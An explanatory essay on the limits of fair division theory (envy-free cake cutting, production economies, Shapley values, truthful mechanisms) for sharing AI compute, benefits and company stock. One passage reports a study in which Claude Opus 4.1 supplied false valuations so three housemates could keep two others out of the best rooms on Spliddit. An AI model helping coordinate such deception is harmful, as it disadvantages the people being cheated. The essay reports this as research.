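# Limits of applying fair division theory to AI benefits and resources

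## What fair division theory promises and what it assumes

Fair division is the study of how to split goods among parties who value them differently, so that each gets a share that meets a stated test of fairness. The goods may be an inheritance, the rooms and rent of a shared house, a plot of land or hours of broadcast time. Mathematicians began studying the problem formally in the 1940s, and economists took it up in the 1960s. Computer scientists have since worked out how many questions about people's preferences a fair split requires.

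Fair division theory may have a new use in dividing the gains from advanced AI. One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles is that AI should benefit as many people as possible. Conn (2018) collected reactions to this principle in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, and two of the people quoted worried less about the aim than about how to carry it out. The principle does not specify what should be shared or how much each person should get.

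Other proposals specify what would be divided. In June 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill that would put half the stock of the largest American AI companies into a public fund (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has floated "universal basic compute", which TechSpot reported would give everybody a share of a future model's computing power to use, resell or donate. The forum discussion *Splitting the Sun Equally* considers giving each person a fraction of the Sun's resources.

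### Three tests of a fair share

The Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus formulated the problem of fair division in the early 1940s while hiding from the Nazis, according to Communications of the ACM's *An Answer to Fair Division's Most Enigmatic Question*, and published a short paper on it in 1948. He asked how to divide a cake among several people when its parts differ and people's tastes do too, so cutting equal-sized slices does not solve the problem. "Cake" is now the standard term for any fixed, divisible good whose parts people value differently.

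Two people can divide a cake fairly by the old method of having one cut and the other choose. Steinhaus extended this to three people, and Science News Explores' *Cake-cutting math offers lessons that go far beyond dessert plates* explains how. Alice cuts three pieces that she values equally, and Bob says which of them he would accept. If he accepts at least two, Carla takes any piece she likes, Bob takes an acceptable one from what remains, and Alice gets the last. If Bob and Carla both reject the same piece, Alice takes it, and the other two recombine the remaining pieces and divide them by cutting and choosing. Everyone gets at least a third by their own valuation. According to Alan Taylor's introduction to Barbanel's *The Geometry of Efficient Fair Division*, Steinhaus's colleagues Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster found another method that works for any number of people, guaranteeing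 each of n people at least 1/n by their own valuation.

Alice may still prefer Bob's share to her own. She has her third, but Bob and Carla may split the rest so that, by her valuation, Bob gets half of the whole cake and Carla a sixth. In the late 1950s the physicist George Gamow and the mathematician Marvin Stern pointed out that when two people divide a cake by cutting and choosing, neither prefers the other's share. They asked whether some procedure could guarantee the same for three or more people.

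Economists arrived at the same test separately. Duncan Foley proposed it in 1967 to judge how an economy distributes its goods. Thomson (2007) notes in *Fair Allocation Rules*, a survey of the field, that Jan Tinbergen had already described the test in 1953 and said he had developed it in conversation with the physicist Ehrenfest.

In the notation for these tests, C is the whole cake, n is the number of parties, Xᵢ is the share party i receives, and Vᵢ is the value party i puts on any piece.

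- A division is proportional when each party gets at least 1/n of the total value by its own valuation: Vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(C)/n for every i.
- A division is envy-free when no party prefers another's share to its own: Vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(Xⱼ) for every i and j.
- A division is efficient (economists also say Pareto efficient) when no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. In symbols, no other division Y has Vᵢ(Yᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(Xᵢ) for every i and a strict inequality for at least one.

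An envy-free division of the whole cake is always proportional, because summing the envy-free inequality over all n shares shows that n × Vᵢ(Xᵢ) is at least Vᵢ(C). A proportional division is always envy-free when there are two parties, but not always when there are three, as Alice's complaint shows. An efficient division can be unfair. For example, giving the whole cake to one person who wants all of it is efficient because any change would make that person worse off.

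### Cut-and-choose in a data centre

Suppose two countries, A and B, share a data centre and must divide its hours. A values the day hours at 70 in total and the night hours at 30. B values them at 40 and 60. Neither country prefers one day hour to another, or one night hour to another.

A cuts, so it needs two pieces that it values equally. It can get them by putting 5/7 of the day in one piece and everything else in the other.

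| Piece | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| 5/7 of the day | 50 | 28.6 |
| 2/7 of the day and all of the night | 50 | 71.4 |

B chooses the second piece and A keeps the first. A does not envy B, since A values both pieces at 50, and B has the piece it prefers. (A cuts honestly here; a cutter that knew B's values could do better for itself.)

The result also happens to be efficient. A would want at least 2.3 per cent of the night in return for one per cent of the day, and B would offer no more than 0.7 per cent, so no trade would be acceptable to both. But an honest cut can also lead to a division that is free of envy and still wasteful. If A had put half the day and half the night in each piece, both countries would have ended with 50 and no envy. If A had then traded its night hours for another 2/7 of the day, A would have risen to 55 and B to 68.6.

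Thomson sets out a theorem that divisible goods can always be divided efficiently and without envy, provided that people want more rather than less and have convex preferences (roughly, they like mixtures at least as well as extremes). The simplest proof gives everyone the same budget and finds prices at which people's purchases exactly use up the goods. Nobody envies anybody, because each person could have afforded anyone else's purchases. In the data centre example, the whole day and the whole night would each cost one country's entire budget. A would buy the day, worth 70 to it, and B would buy the night, worth 60 to it. Universal basic compute with a right of resale would resemble this arrangement, since everyone would start with the same share and trade from there.

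Both the cut and the market pass all three tests, but A does better under the market (70 against 50) and B does better under the cut (71.4 against 60). The tests rule out bad divisions but don't determine which of the good ones to adopt, so the parties may still disagree about which to choose.

### Why the test appeals

Envy-freeness applies the same condition to every party, regardless of who they are. Two parties with the same preferences must therefore receive shares that they find equally good.

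The test also avoids comparing one party's happiness with another's, because both sides of the inequality Vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(Xⱼ) use the same party's valuation. If B had stated its values as 400 and 600 instead of 40 and 60, it would have made the same choice and the division would have been the same. A planner who wanted the greatest total happiness would have to decide whether a point to A is worth as much as a point to B, which is hard to agree on when A and B are two countries, or a rich person and a poor one.

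An envy-free procedure also offers some protection against cheats. Aziz and Mackenzie (2016) note in *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol* that an honest party will not envy anyone even if the others misreport their values.

Thomson stresses that the envy test only compares one bundle with another and involves no resentment. The standard theory assumes that people care only about their own bundle. It therefore does not cover a government that would give up some of its own computing hours to keep a rival from having any.

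### Procedures for any number of parties

Around 1960 John Selfridge and John Conway independently answered Gamow and Stern's question for three people, with a procedure that never needs more than five cuts. In 1995 Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published a procedure for any number of people. It always finishes, but the number of steps depends on people's preferences and has no upper limit, even with four people.

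Researchers measure such procedures by how many questions the parties must answer. A party can be asked either how much a given piece of cake is worth to them or where they would cut to get a piece of a given worth. Aziz and Mackenzie found the first upper limit on the number of questions that depends only on n, the number of people. Their limit was a tower of six n's, each the exponent of the one below. Even for two people, according to Communications of the ACM, the number of digits in that limit is itself a number with almost 20,000 digits.

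Older accounts that treat envy-free division among many parties as hopeless in practice for this reason are now out of date. In September 2026, *Cutting Down the Tower* (Ye and Bai, 2026) lowered the ceiling to 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n. A month later, *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) used random choices to reduce the average number of questions to roughly n³⁰, whatever the parties' preferences. The protocol in *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026), published in November, needs neither exponentially many questions nor random choices. The paper's main theorem, which has a proof in the proof-checking language Lean, gives a ceiling of order n⁷ log n, and a variant of the protocol lowers this to n⁶ log n.

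All these protocols rest on the idea that it is easy to divide most of a cake without envy but hard to allocate the leftovers. Party i is said to dominate party j if i would not envy j even if j received all the leftovers. For example, i dominates j if i values its own share at 40, j's share at 30 and all the leftovers at 10. Once every party outside some group dominates every party inside it, the outsiders can keep their shares and leave, and the smaller group divides the leftovers by the same method.

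In each round of Aziz's protocol, one party cuts the leftovers into n pieces that it values equally, and each party receives the end part of a different piece, trimmed so that no party envies another. If no group can yet withdraw, the protocol may reassign pieces to increase some party's advantage, then use small parts of the leftovers to repair any envy this causes. Finding the right trims used to be the slow step because earlier protocols searched through the possible orders of parties and pieces. Aziz's protocol tests all the possible assignments together against a shared table of answers, and each failed test eliminates at least half of the remaining assignments.

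For five parties, n⁶ log n comes to about 25,000 questions. For two hundred, which is roughly the number of states in the world, it comes to about 3 × 10¹⁴. These are worst-case figures, and they leave out a constant factor. Software could plausibly answer the questions on behalf of a few parties, but a division among all states could still require an enormous number. Proportional division needs far fewer questions, around n log n, or about a thousand for two hundred parties.

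Each party's share may also consist of scattered pieces. If each party must have a single unbroken piece, no finite procedure can guarantee an envy-free division among three or more parties. This limit hardly matters for computing time, but it could matter a good deal for territory. Some goods can't be divided at all. Hsu (2025) points out in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* that when two people want the same indivisible item, one will envy the other. Researchers then use weaker tests, such as allowing envy if it would disappear once the envied person gave up one item.

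### What the results take for granted

Computing power and company shares can be divided finely enough, so neither divisibility nor the number of questions is the main obstacle for these goods, at least with few parties. The guarantees also depend on five other conditions, and a scheme for dividing AI's benefits could fail any of them.

- The good already exists and its amount is fixed. Thomson's basic model concerns a stock of goods that nobody in the model had to produce, and the data centre has the same 24 hours a day whatever A and B agree. Once people of differing productivity must make the goods, a division that is both envy-free and efficient may not exist.
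- Everyone knows who the claimants are. The number n comes before the first cut, and the definitions give no reason why A and B should share the centre while a third country, whose river cools it, gets nothing.
- Valuations are finite, and the parties report them honestly. A country that set no limit on the worth of the night hours could not say where half the value lies, and one that answers falsely has no guarantee about its own share.
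- Nobody has a better alternative. In the basic model the parties own the goods collectively, so none of them starts with anything to fall back on. A accepts 50 because it would otherwise have no hours. If A could build its own centre and get 60 from it, freedom from envy would be a poor reason to stay.
- Someone enforces the result. The protocols end when each party has been told its share. B must then actually stop running its jobs when A's hours begin, and the theorems do not cover the case in which it carries on.

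## Deciding what is to be divided when AI creates the value

The two countries were dividing data centre hours that already existed, but most of what people hope to share from AI doesn't exist yet. Someone must first build the chips, train the models and sell the services. The economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proved in 1974 that when the parties differ in how much they can produce, a division that is both envy-free and efficient may be impossible. Thomson notes that the preferences in their theorem are quite ordinary.

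### Why production breaks the envy test

Production changes the problem because each party's share includes its leisure as well as output. Suppose two workers, A and B, each have one unit of time to spend on work or rest.

| | Output from one unit of time | Value put on a unit of output | Value put on a unit of leisure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

If A is resting at all, it could work a little more and keep the extra output. It would gain 1.1 for every 1 it gave up, and B would be no worse off, so A works full time in every efficient division. If B is working and has some output, it could stop and take the lost output from its own share. It would lose 0.2 and gain 1, so B rests. That leaves one unit of output, of which A receives a and B receives b, with a + b = 1.

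- A does not envy B if 1.1a ≥ 1.1b + 1, which means that a must exceed b by at least 0.91.
- B does not envy A if 2b + 1 ≥ 2a, which means that a can exceed b by at most 0.5.

No division is both efficient and envy-free, even in the corner case where B gets no output. A division in which B works for A's benefit can then be efficient, because B has nothing to compensate A with if B stops working. But B's own share is worth at most 1 to B, while A's share is worth at least 2 to B, so B envies A.

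Each can even envy the other. If A gets 0.95 and B gets 0.05, A values its own share at 1.045 and B's at 1.055, while B values its own at 1.1 and A's at 1.9. If the goods already existed, two parties who envied each other would swap, but A and B can't, because if B did the work there would be only 0.1 units to share. They could avoid envy by both resting, but both would be worse off, with only 1 each.

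The problem arises here because A, the more productive worker, also asks more for its leisure, 0.91 units of output against 0.5 for B. If A and B exchanged valuations, A could take 0.85 and B 0.15, and neither would envy the other. Thomson reports a general result by Thomas Piketty that when people make a single good from labour and output is proportional to work, envy-free and efficient divisions exist if less productive people always ask more for giving up leisure. Such divisions also exist if everyone has the same abilities or the same preferences, but this is unlikely among countries or companies.

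### How far the result reaches AI

Pazner and Schmeidler did not write about AI, and their example only works if the owner of an input can enjoy it instead of using it for production. A researcher can spend time on leisure instead of work, but a chip is arguably of no use to anyone until it computes something.

Kranich (2017), in *Equity in Production Economies with Dedicated Factors*, proves that envy-free and efficient divisions do exist for inputs of the second kind, which nobody can consume directly. The proof again relies on a market with equal budgets, which here come from equal shares of the inputs and of the profits. Kranich has raw materials in mind but suggests that the result might extend to manufactured inputs, which would include chips. He excludes labour and leaves open the case of inputs that people can either consume or use in production. Electricity is one such input, since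 it can power either a household or a data centre.

The proof also assumes that everyone owns the inputs in common. Today companies own most of the chips, so a scheme would have to change who owns them before it could rely on this result.

Kranich thinks envy-freeness is the wrong test here. In his example, one person cares only about good 1 and another only about good 2. If all the inputs go into good 1 and the first person consumes it all, the second gets nothing but doesn't envy the first, because the second has no use for good 1. The division is also efficient, since making any of good 2 would leave less of good 1 for the first person. Similarly, if a cluster of chips produced only entertainment while some people wanted only medical research, the division could also be envy-free and efficient.

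Kranich proposes two other tests. An allocation passes the first if nobody would prefer a share that another person *could* have received had the inputs gone to different uses. An equal-ownership market always passes this test with two people, but can fail it with three or more. In the second test, people first agree on a rule for dividing whatever is produced. Each then names the production plan that would suit them best under that rule, and the group adopts a weighted average of these plans. Kranich shows that some set of weights gives an efficient result if preferences and technology are sufficiently well behaved. But these weights may be unequal, so one person may have more say than another over what the chips do.

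Kranich's existence result also assumes diminishing returns, where each further unit of input adds less output than the one before. AI may not fit this assumption, because training a model costs a great deal before anyone can use it, while serving each additional user costs comparatively little. Rajiv Vohra proved in 1992 that divisions that are both envy-free and efficient may not exist when production has increasing returns, even if no party has special skills. According to Thomson, a fixed cost alone is enough for a counterexample. Training costs also create a problem for the market argument. A company that charges only the cost of serving each additional user never recovers the cost of training, but if it charges more, it turns away some people who would have paid what it costs to serve them.

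Vohra's theorem doesn't establish whether any particular AI industry has this problem. But it means we can't assume the reassuring result for chips holds, because that result doesn't cover researchers' skills or the cost of training.

Vohra offered a weaker test that can always be met when no party has special skills. It requires that, for each party, there is some division that everyone likes exactly as much as the actual one and in which that party envies nobody. This division can differ from party to party, so some parties may still envy others under the actual division.

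### Repairs and what they cost

Hal Varian proposed in 1974 adjusting envy for productivity. Under his test, B's envy counts only if B would want A's share of the output even if it also had to produce as much as A does. B would need ten units of time for that and has only one, so its envy no longer counts. A's envy still counts, because B produces nothing and A could do the same. A must therefore keep at least 95 per cent of the output, and may keep all of it.

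Thomson points out that this repair lets highly productive people keep the benefits of their skills. That may be reasonable if they earned those skills through long study, but less so if they were born with them. The repair also requires a way to tell who produced what. This would be hard for an AI model because its value comes jointly from chips, researchers, training data and earlier published research.

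At the other extreme, everyone has an equal claim on everyone's time. A and B must then each buy back their own leisure at the price of what they could have produced. A works full time and gives B half of what it makes, for B's claim on A's time. B rests and pays A only 0.05 units for A's claim on B's time, because B's time produces so little.

Pazner and Schmeidler's own answer, egalitarian-equivalence, compares each party's share with an imaginary bundle of leisure and output instead of with the other parties' shares. A division passes if every party likes its share exactly as much as this one bundle. Efficient divisions of this kind exist under weak assumptions, but the choice of bundle greatly affects what each party gets. In the example, a bundle with no leisure and 0.75 units of output gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. A bundle with full leisure and 0.045 units of output gives A about 0.95.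 If the bundle must contain leisure and output in the same proportions as the average share, A gets 0.84.

| Rule | Output to A | Output to B | A's value | B's value | Who envies whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps what it makes (passes Varian's test) | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | B envies A |
| Egalitarian-equivalence, average proportions | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 1.32 | Each envies the other |
| Equal claims on everyone's time, priced at what it produces | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 1.90 | A envies B |

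Egalitarian-equivalence has another drawback when there are three or more parties. Thomson describes cases in which every efficient division that satisfies it gives one party more of every good than it gives another party. Even when the goods already exist, one party may receive everything.

In the last two rows of the table, A would be better off resting, which is worth 1 to it. These rules therefore work only if someone can force A to produce. If A is free to choose, it stops working if it must give up more than about 9 per cent of what it makes. That figure is specific to this example, but any scheme that redistributes a product before its makers have made it faces the same difficulty.

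### Paying for contribution

A scheme could pay each contributor for what they add instead of trying to remove envy. The best-known rule of this kind is the Shapley value, which pays each contributor the average of what they add across all the orders in which the contributors could join.

A thought experiment from 2009 uses black holes to show how pooling resources can create extra value. Every useful activity produces entropy (roughly, disorder), and a very advanced civilisation would need somewhere to dump it. The entropy that a black hole can hold grows with the square of its mass, so people who pool their matter can do more than they could separately. Suppose Alice has 3 units of mass and Bob has 2. Separately, they could dump 9 and 4 units of entropy, but together they could dump 25.

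If Alice joins first she adds 9, and if she joins second she adds 25 − 4 = 21, so her Shapley value is 15. Bob adds 4 or 16, so his is 10. Splitting the 25 in proportion to mass gives the same answer.

The Shapley value and the proportional split agree here because the value happens to grow with the square of the mass. If it grew with the cube, the total would be 125. Alice would add 27 if she joined first and 117 if she joined second, while Bob would add 8 or 98. The Shapley value averages these contributions, giving Alice 72 and Bob 53, whereas the proportional split would give them 75 and 50. With two parties, the Shapley value gives each what they could have made alone plus half of the gain from cooperating, and under the cube law that gain is much larger than what either could make alone.

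The difference also lets people game the Shapley value. Suppose three people have masses of 3, 1 and 2, again with a cube law. The Shapley value gives them 102, 40 and 74. If the first person gives one unit of mass to the second before the division, all three have 2 and each receives 72. The total mass hasn't changed, but the first two now receive 144 together instead of 142, and the third loses 2. AI companies might do something similar by moving chips between partners or subsidiaries. A proportional split prevents this, and it is the only rule that does if people can transfer mass freely and those who contribute nothing receive nothing.

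Proportional division needs a common unit for measuring contributions, but there is no obvious exchange rate between a chip, a researcher and a collection of books used as training data. The Shapley value avoids this problem because it depends only on what each group of contributors could produce. With twenty contributors, however, calculating it means valuing more than a million groups. The calculation also assumes that what a group can produce doesn't depend on what everyone else does, which is doubtful for AI companies that compete for the same customers.

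Neither rule is envy-free, because Bob would rather have 15 than 10. Both also give nothing to people who contribute nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of benefiting as many people as possible.

### What the company-share proposals divide

The main proposals of 2026 don't try to measure anyone's contribution. They transfer a fixed percentage of company stock.

Sanders's proposal is the largest. His bill would collect half of the companies' stock for the public through a one-time tax on the companies, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. The government would also get voting shares and board seats, with the power to block company decisions. The bill had not become law when the article appeared in July 2026.

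The same article, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had offered to donate between 1 and 5 per cent of its equity to the government. The stake would help start a "Public Wealth Fund", which could invest in AI companies and companies that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Altman and White House officials had discussed a government stake for more than a year but had not agreed final terms.

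Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, announced its own plan in October. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company commits 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which might donate large sums to nonprofits or pay money to "specific populations". Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had not settled how their schemes would work or who would choose the beneficiaries. Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, still described the fund as a plan.

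At that valuation, 5 per cent of Anthropic is worth $75 billion, or about $220 for each American and $9 for each person in the world, so the choice of claimants matters as much as the percentage. If every claimant gets the same payment, none of them envies another's, whether the stake is 1 per cent or 50 per cent and whoever is left out. The envy test therefore does little to settle the two questions on which these proposals differ most, which are how large the stake should be and who should share it.

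The proposals also divide only part of what AI produces. A shareholder has a claim on a company's profits, but not on the benefits to its customers or the profits of other businesses that use its models. Owning stock doesn't give anyone computing power either. Sanders's bill would give the public some control over the companies as well as money. Under Anthropic's plan, the company keeps control of the fund's shares until the fund gives them away or sells them.

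The main economic objection to a large stake is that it would leave less to share. If half the stock goes to the public, a founder who used to gain two cents from each extra dollar of company value would gain one. Investors might also put less money into the next successful company, expecting the government to tax it the same way. A supporter of the bill could reply that a one-time tax falls on value that already exists, and that the remaining shareholders still gain whenever the company does. This reply is convincing only if people believe the tax will not be repeated.

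A small stake should harm incentives less, though its percentage can understate the effect. If Anthropic's baseline value is 100, the other shareholders start with 95 and the fund with 5. If the value then rises to 150 and the board raises the fund's stake to 7 per cent, the other shareholders have 139.5 and the fund has 10.5. The fund has gained 5.5, or 11 per cent of the growth. The board seats in Sanders's bill could reduce output more directly, because the government could stop a company from building something. People who think AI is developing too fast may see that as a reason to support the bill.

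## Finding out what each party values

Dividing computing hours, chips or territory well requires knowing what each party values, unlike making equal cash payments from a fund. A good division gives each party the parts it wants most, and only the parties know which those are. The two countries in the data centre example answered honestly, but country A could have done better by lying.

### Lying in cut-and-choose

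Suppose A knows that B values the day hours at 40 and the night hours at 60. A can offer B 5/6 of the night plus a few minutes, instead of cutting the hours into two pieces that A values equally. B values 5/6 of the night and the rest of the hours at 50 each, so the extra minutes are enough to make B take the offered piece. A keeps the whole day and almost 1/6 of the night.

| | Value to A | Value to B |
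|---|---|---|
| A cuts honestly | 50 | 71.4 |
| A uses what it knows about B | 75 | 50 |

B has lost 21.4. But the new division is still proportional, envy-free and efficient, so none of the three tests reveals what A did.

One reply is that an honest party can always secure half. A gets half by cutting honestly, and B gets at least half by choosing the piece it prefers, wherever A cuts. A's trick can therefore only take what B would have had above 50. This is a good reply if the scheme is meant to guarantee a minimum, but a weaker one if it is meant to share the gains from differing tastes, because here A takes all of them.

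A's trick is also risky. If B really values the night at 55, B will choose the day and the remaining sixth of the night, leaving A with a piece that A values at only 25. In *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, Bu, Song and Tao (2021) define a formal test for this risk. A proportional procedure passes if every lie that might help a party might also leave it with less than 1/n of the total. Cut-and-choose passes, as does another envy-free procedure they construct.

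This protection depends on the parties not knowing each other's values. Governments and large companies study their rivals, and B's past use of the data centre might show A which hours B wants. B could also mislead A into believing that B values day and night equally. A would then have to offer B the whole night, which is really worth 60 to B.

### When honesty can be guaranteed

In a truthful mechanism, no party can gain by misreporting what it values, whatever the others report. Let Vᵢ be party i's true valuation, R the reports of everyone else, and Mᵢ the share the mechanism gives party i based on all the reports. The mechanism is truthful if Vᵢ(Mᵢ(Vᵢ, R)) ≥ Vᵢ(Mᵢ(Wᵢ, R)) for every party i, every false report Wᵢ and every R.

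*Truth, justice, and cake cutting* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2013) presents a procedure that is truthful, proportional, envy-free and efficient for any number of parties. It works only if each party wants some parts of the cake equally and the rest not at all. One of the paper's examples is a computing server that each researcher can use only at certain times. With two parties, each gets the hours that only it wants, and the procedure divides the hours both want to make the two totals as equal as possible.

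Suppose A can use the server from midnight to 4 p.m. and B from 8 a.m. to midnight. Each gets eight uncontested hours and four contested ones, or 12 in all. If A pretends it can't use the hours before 4 a.m., it receives six contested hours instead of four. But the procedure then leaves the hours before 4 a.m. unused, so A gets only 10 hours in total. If A instead claims the whole day, it still gets 12 hours, but some of them may be hours it can't use.

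Most parties have more graded values, like A's 70 and 30. Chen and colleagues asked whether a truthful and fair procedure exists for such values too. Bu and colleagues proved that no procedure can be both truthful and proportional unless it uses chance, even when there are only two parties, both want every part of the cake, and the procedure may throw some of it away. Without chance, a truthful procedure cannot even guarantee each party 97.4 per cent of its proportional share. Bu and colleagues left open whether it could guarantee some smaller fraction.

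The proof uses six pairs of valuations, chosen so that a false report by one party can make one pair look like another. If the procedure is truthful, neither party can gain from such a lie, so the division in one case restricts the division in the next. In the first five cases, these restrictions leave only one possible division. In the sixth, one party must get almost all of a particular quarter of the cake, but the other needs about half of that quarter to reach its proportional share.

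The theorem doesn't apply if the parties agree in advance on a list of goods that are each uniform, such as day hours and night hours. Giving each country half of each good is truthful, because the division ignores their reports, and envy-free, because the shares are identical. When the resource is a cake, a party can also lie about where one good ends and the next begins, for example by claiming that its night-time demand starts at 10 p.m. instead of 8 p.m.

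Chen and colleagues get a similar result for cakes. To divide a cake among n parties, they cut it into n pieces that every party values at exactly 1/n of the whole, then hand the pieces out at random. Lying can't raise a party's expected value, which is 1/n of the whole whatever the party reports. Such pieces always exist, but Chen and colleagues knew of no general method for finding them.

Both solutions give up the gains available when countries value goods differently. If the countries split every good evenly, each gets 50, whereas the equal-budget market gave A 70 and B 60.

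That market isn't truthful either. Suppose A reports that it values the day at 41 and the night at 59. This raises the price of the night and lowers the price of the day, so A can buy the whole day and 15 per cent of the night. The true value of A's share rises from 70 to 74.6, while the value of B's falls from 60 to 50.8. Universal basic compute with a right of resale would face the same problem if a few large traders could move the price, but a single small holder among millions would have little effect on it.

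A party that lies alone in such a market can gain only a limited amount. In this example, the market gives the same result as the maximum Nash welfare rule, which chooses the division with the greatest product of the parties' values. According to *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025), a party that lies alone under this rule can at most double what it would get by telling the truth. Bu and colleagues find limits of this kind unconvincing, because a party will still lie if it can gain anything, and the outcome is then hard to predict.

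Lying can do more damage when the goods are indivisible, such as whole data centres. A standard procedure, envy-cycle elimination, gives each item in turn to a party that nobody envies. If everyone is envied, there must be a circle of parties in which each envies the next, so each takes the next party's items. This is repeated until there is someone nobody envies. A party that reports honestly may still envy another, but that envy would disappear if the other party gave up one item.

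Amanatidis, Birmpas and Reiffenhäuser (2026), in *Envy Cycle Elimination with Strategic Agents*, studied what happens to this guarantee when parties choose whichever reports serve them best. They compared four versions of the procedure, which differ in how it picks the next party and item. When the value of a bundle is the sum of its items' values, the results are:

- With two parties, the guarantee survives in three versions. In the fourth, a party's bundle is still worth at least half of the other's bundle minus one item.
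- With three parties, that fraction falls to a third in the two versions where each party gets the item it ranks highest. In the simplest version, the guarantee can fail completely.
- With four or more parties, the guarantee can fail completely in every version, even when no party could gain by changing its report.

A party that ends up envious in this way could have kept the guarantee by telling the truth, but it would not have received a better bundle. Its lie may have helped another party more than it helped itself.

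### What people do in practice

Theorems show that people can gain by lying about what they value, but they may not know how to do it. The designers of Spliddit, a website that helps housemates divide rooms and rent, assumed that few users understood its algorithm well enough to manipulate it. In *When AI Democratizes Exploitation*, Verma and Unnikrishnan (2025) tested whether a chatbot could help users do so. They told Claude Opus 4.1 about five people sharing a $36 rent and asked how three of them could keep the other two out of the best three rooms. The chatbot supplied false values for the three to report, and the plan got them those rooms on Spliddit's demonstration page.

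But the plan didn't make the three liars better off. When everyone reported honestly, each person's room was worth $0.80 more to them than its rent. After the lie, one liar was still $0.80 ahead, but the other two were paying $0.20 and $1.20 more than their rooms were worth to them. The two victims were still $0.80 ahead, because their worse rooms had lower rents.

The experiment covers only a few invented cases. It shows that a chatbot can coordinate a lie for people who don't understand the procedure, but not that they will profit from it. Profitable lies can still be easy to find. Working out A's false report of 41 and 59 takes only a few lines of algebra, well within the ability of current AI models.

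Users of shared computers have been gaming the rules for years without this kind of help. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule for sharing processors and memory that equalises users' shares of whichever resource each needs most. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. One user's tasks each need 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and another's need 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. Under the rule, the first user runs three tasks and the second runs two, so the first gets two-thirds of the memory and the second gets two-thirds of the processors. If the first user claimed to need 6 gigabytes per task, it would get only enough processors for 2.25 tasks instead of three.

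Users never gain by lying under this rule if they need resources in fixed proportions. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah identify this assumption in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* as the basis for the rule's good properties. A company that could replace some of its memory with extra processors would not satisfy the assumption.

The slides for the 2011 work *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* describe two cases of users cheating at unnamed companies. A cloud provider set separate quotas for two stages of data processing, and users who found the first quota too low ran first-stage work in slots meant for the second. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, so some users ran pointless loops to inflate their usage. More recently, some users of the University of Florida's computing cluster ran fake workloads to get around a rule against leaving GPUs idle, according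 to the university's *Idle GPU Policy and Guidance*.

Some users of research computing systems exaggerate how much time they need. For *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven British organisations involved in research computing and received ten survey replies, mostly from people who run or support such systems. The replies described users routinely requesting more time than their jobs needed. This is partly a sensible precaution, because the system may stop a job that exceeds its requested time.

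Zachariadis and colleagues assume this padding will continue and recommend comparing what users request with what they consume. That would catch padding, but users can fake consumption too, as they did with the pointless loops and fake workloads. None of these cases involves countries or AI companies dividing a fixed stock of computing power, but those parties would have far more to gain from cheating.

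### Claimants who can copy themselves

A party can also gain by increasing the number of claimants. Suppose ten claimants share 100 units of computing power equally, and one of them is a digital mind (a mind that runs on a computer). If it makes nine copies of itself, there are 19 claimants with about 5.3 units each. The digital mind and its copies now hold 52.6 units, while each of the other nine claimants has lost almost half of its share. The division is still envy-free because all the shares are equal.

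Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that software can be copied exactly and very quickly if there is enough hardware. Digital minds could therefore multiply much faster than people. A company could also create copies just to collect their shares.

One proposed fix is to count a mind and all its copies as a single claimant. The ten copies would then share 10 units, so copying would gain nothing. But after twenty years, a copy may have its own memories, friends and plans, and it would still get only a tenth of what a mind built from scratch would get. If the rule instead gave copies separate claims once they differed enough, their maker could get around this by altering each one slightly before switching it on.

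Another option is to fix the list of claimants on a certain date and require anyone who later creates a new mind to support it from their own share. This also removes the reward for copying, but it leaves new minds dependent on their makers, and few people would accept the same rule for human children.

### When one party gains far more than another

Even if all parties report honestly what they value, someone must still decide how much weight to give each party's gains. Shulman and Bostrom argue that some digital minds could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Such minds might be cheaper to run, experience more in each second or feel more intense pleasure.

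Suppose A and B are dividing 100 identical units of computing power, and A has no use for more than 10. A split of 10 to A and 90 to B is envy-free. It is also efficient, whereas an equal split would waste 40 units on A.

Suppose A and B both have linear value, so each further unit is worth as much to them as the last. Whoever has fewer units envies the other, so only an equal split is envy-free. This is true even if B gains 1,000 times as much from each unit as A does. Other rules give very different results.

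| Rule | Units to A | Units to B | A's welfare | B's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total welfare | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Equal welfare | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 199.8 |
| Envy-free | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50,000 | 50,050 |

To add or equalise welfare, someone must first establish that B gains 1,000 times as much as A, and there is no agreed way to measure this. B would also have a reason to exaggerate its gains under a rule that adds welfare and to understate them under one that equalises it. The envy test doesn't need this figure, so our inability to compare the welfare of humans and digital minds is a problem only for the other two rules.

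The envy test is designed to leave out the size of B's gains. Someone confident in the figure of 1,000 may see that as a serious flaw, because almost half of the possible welfare is lost under the equal split.

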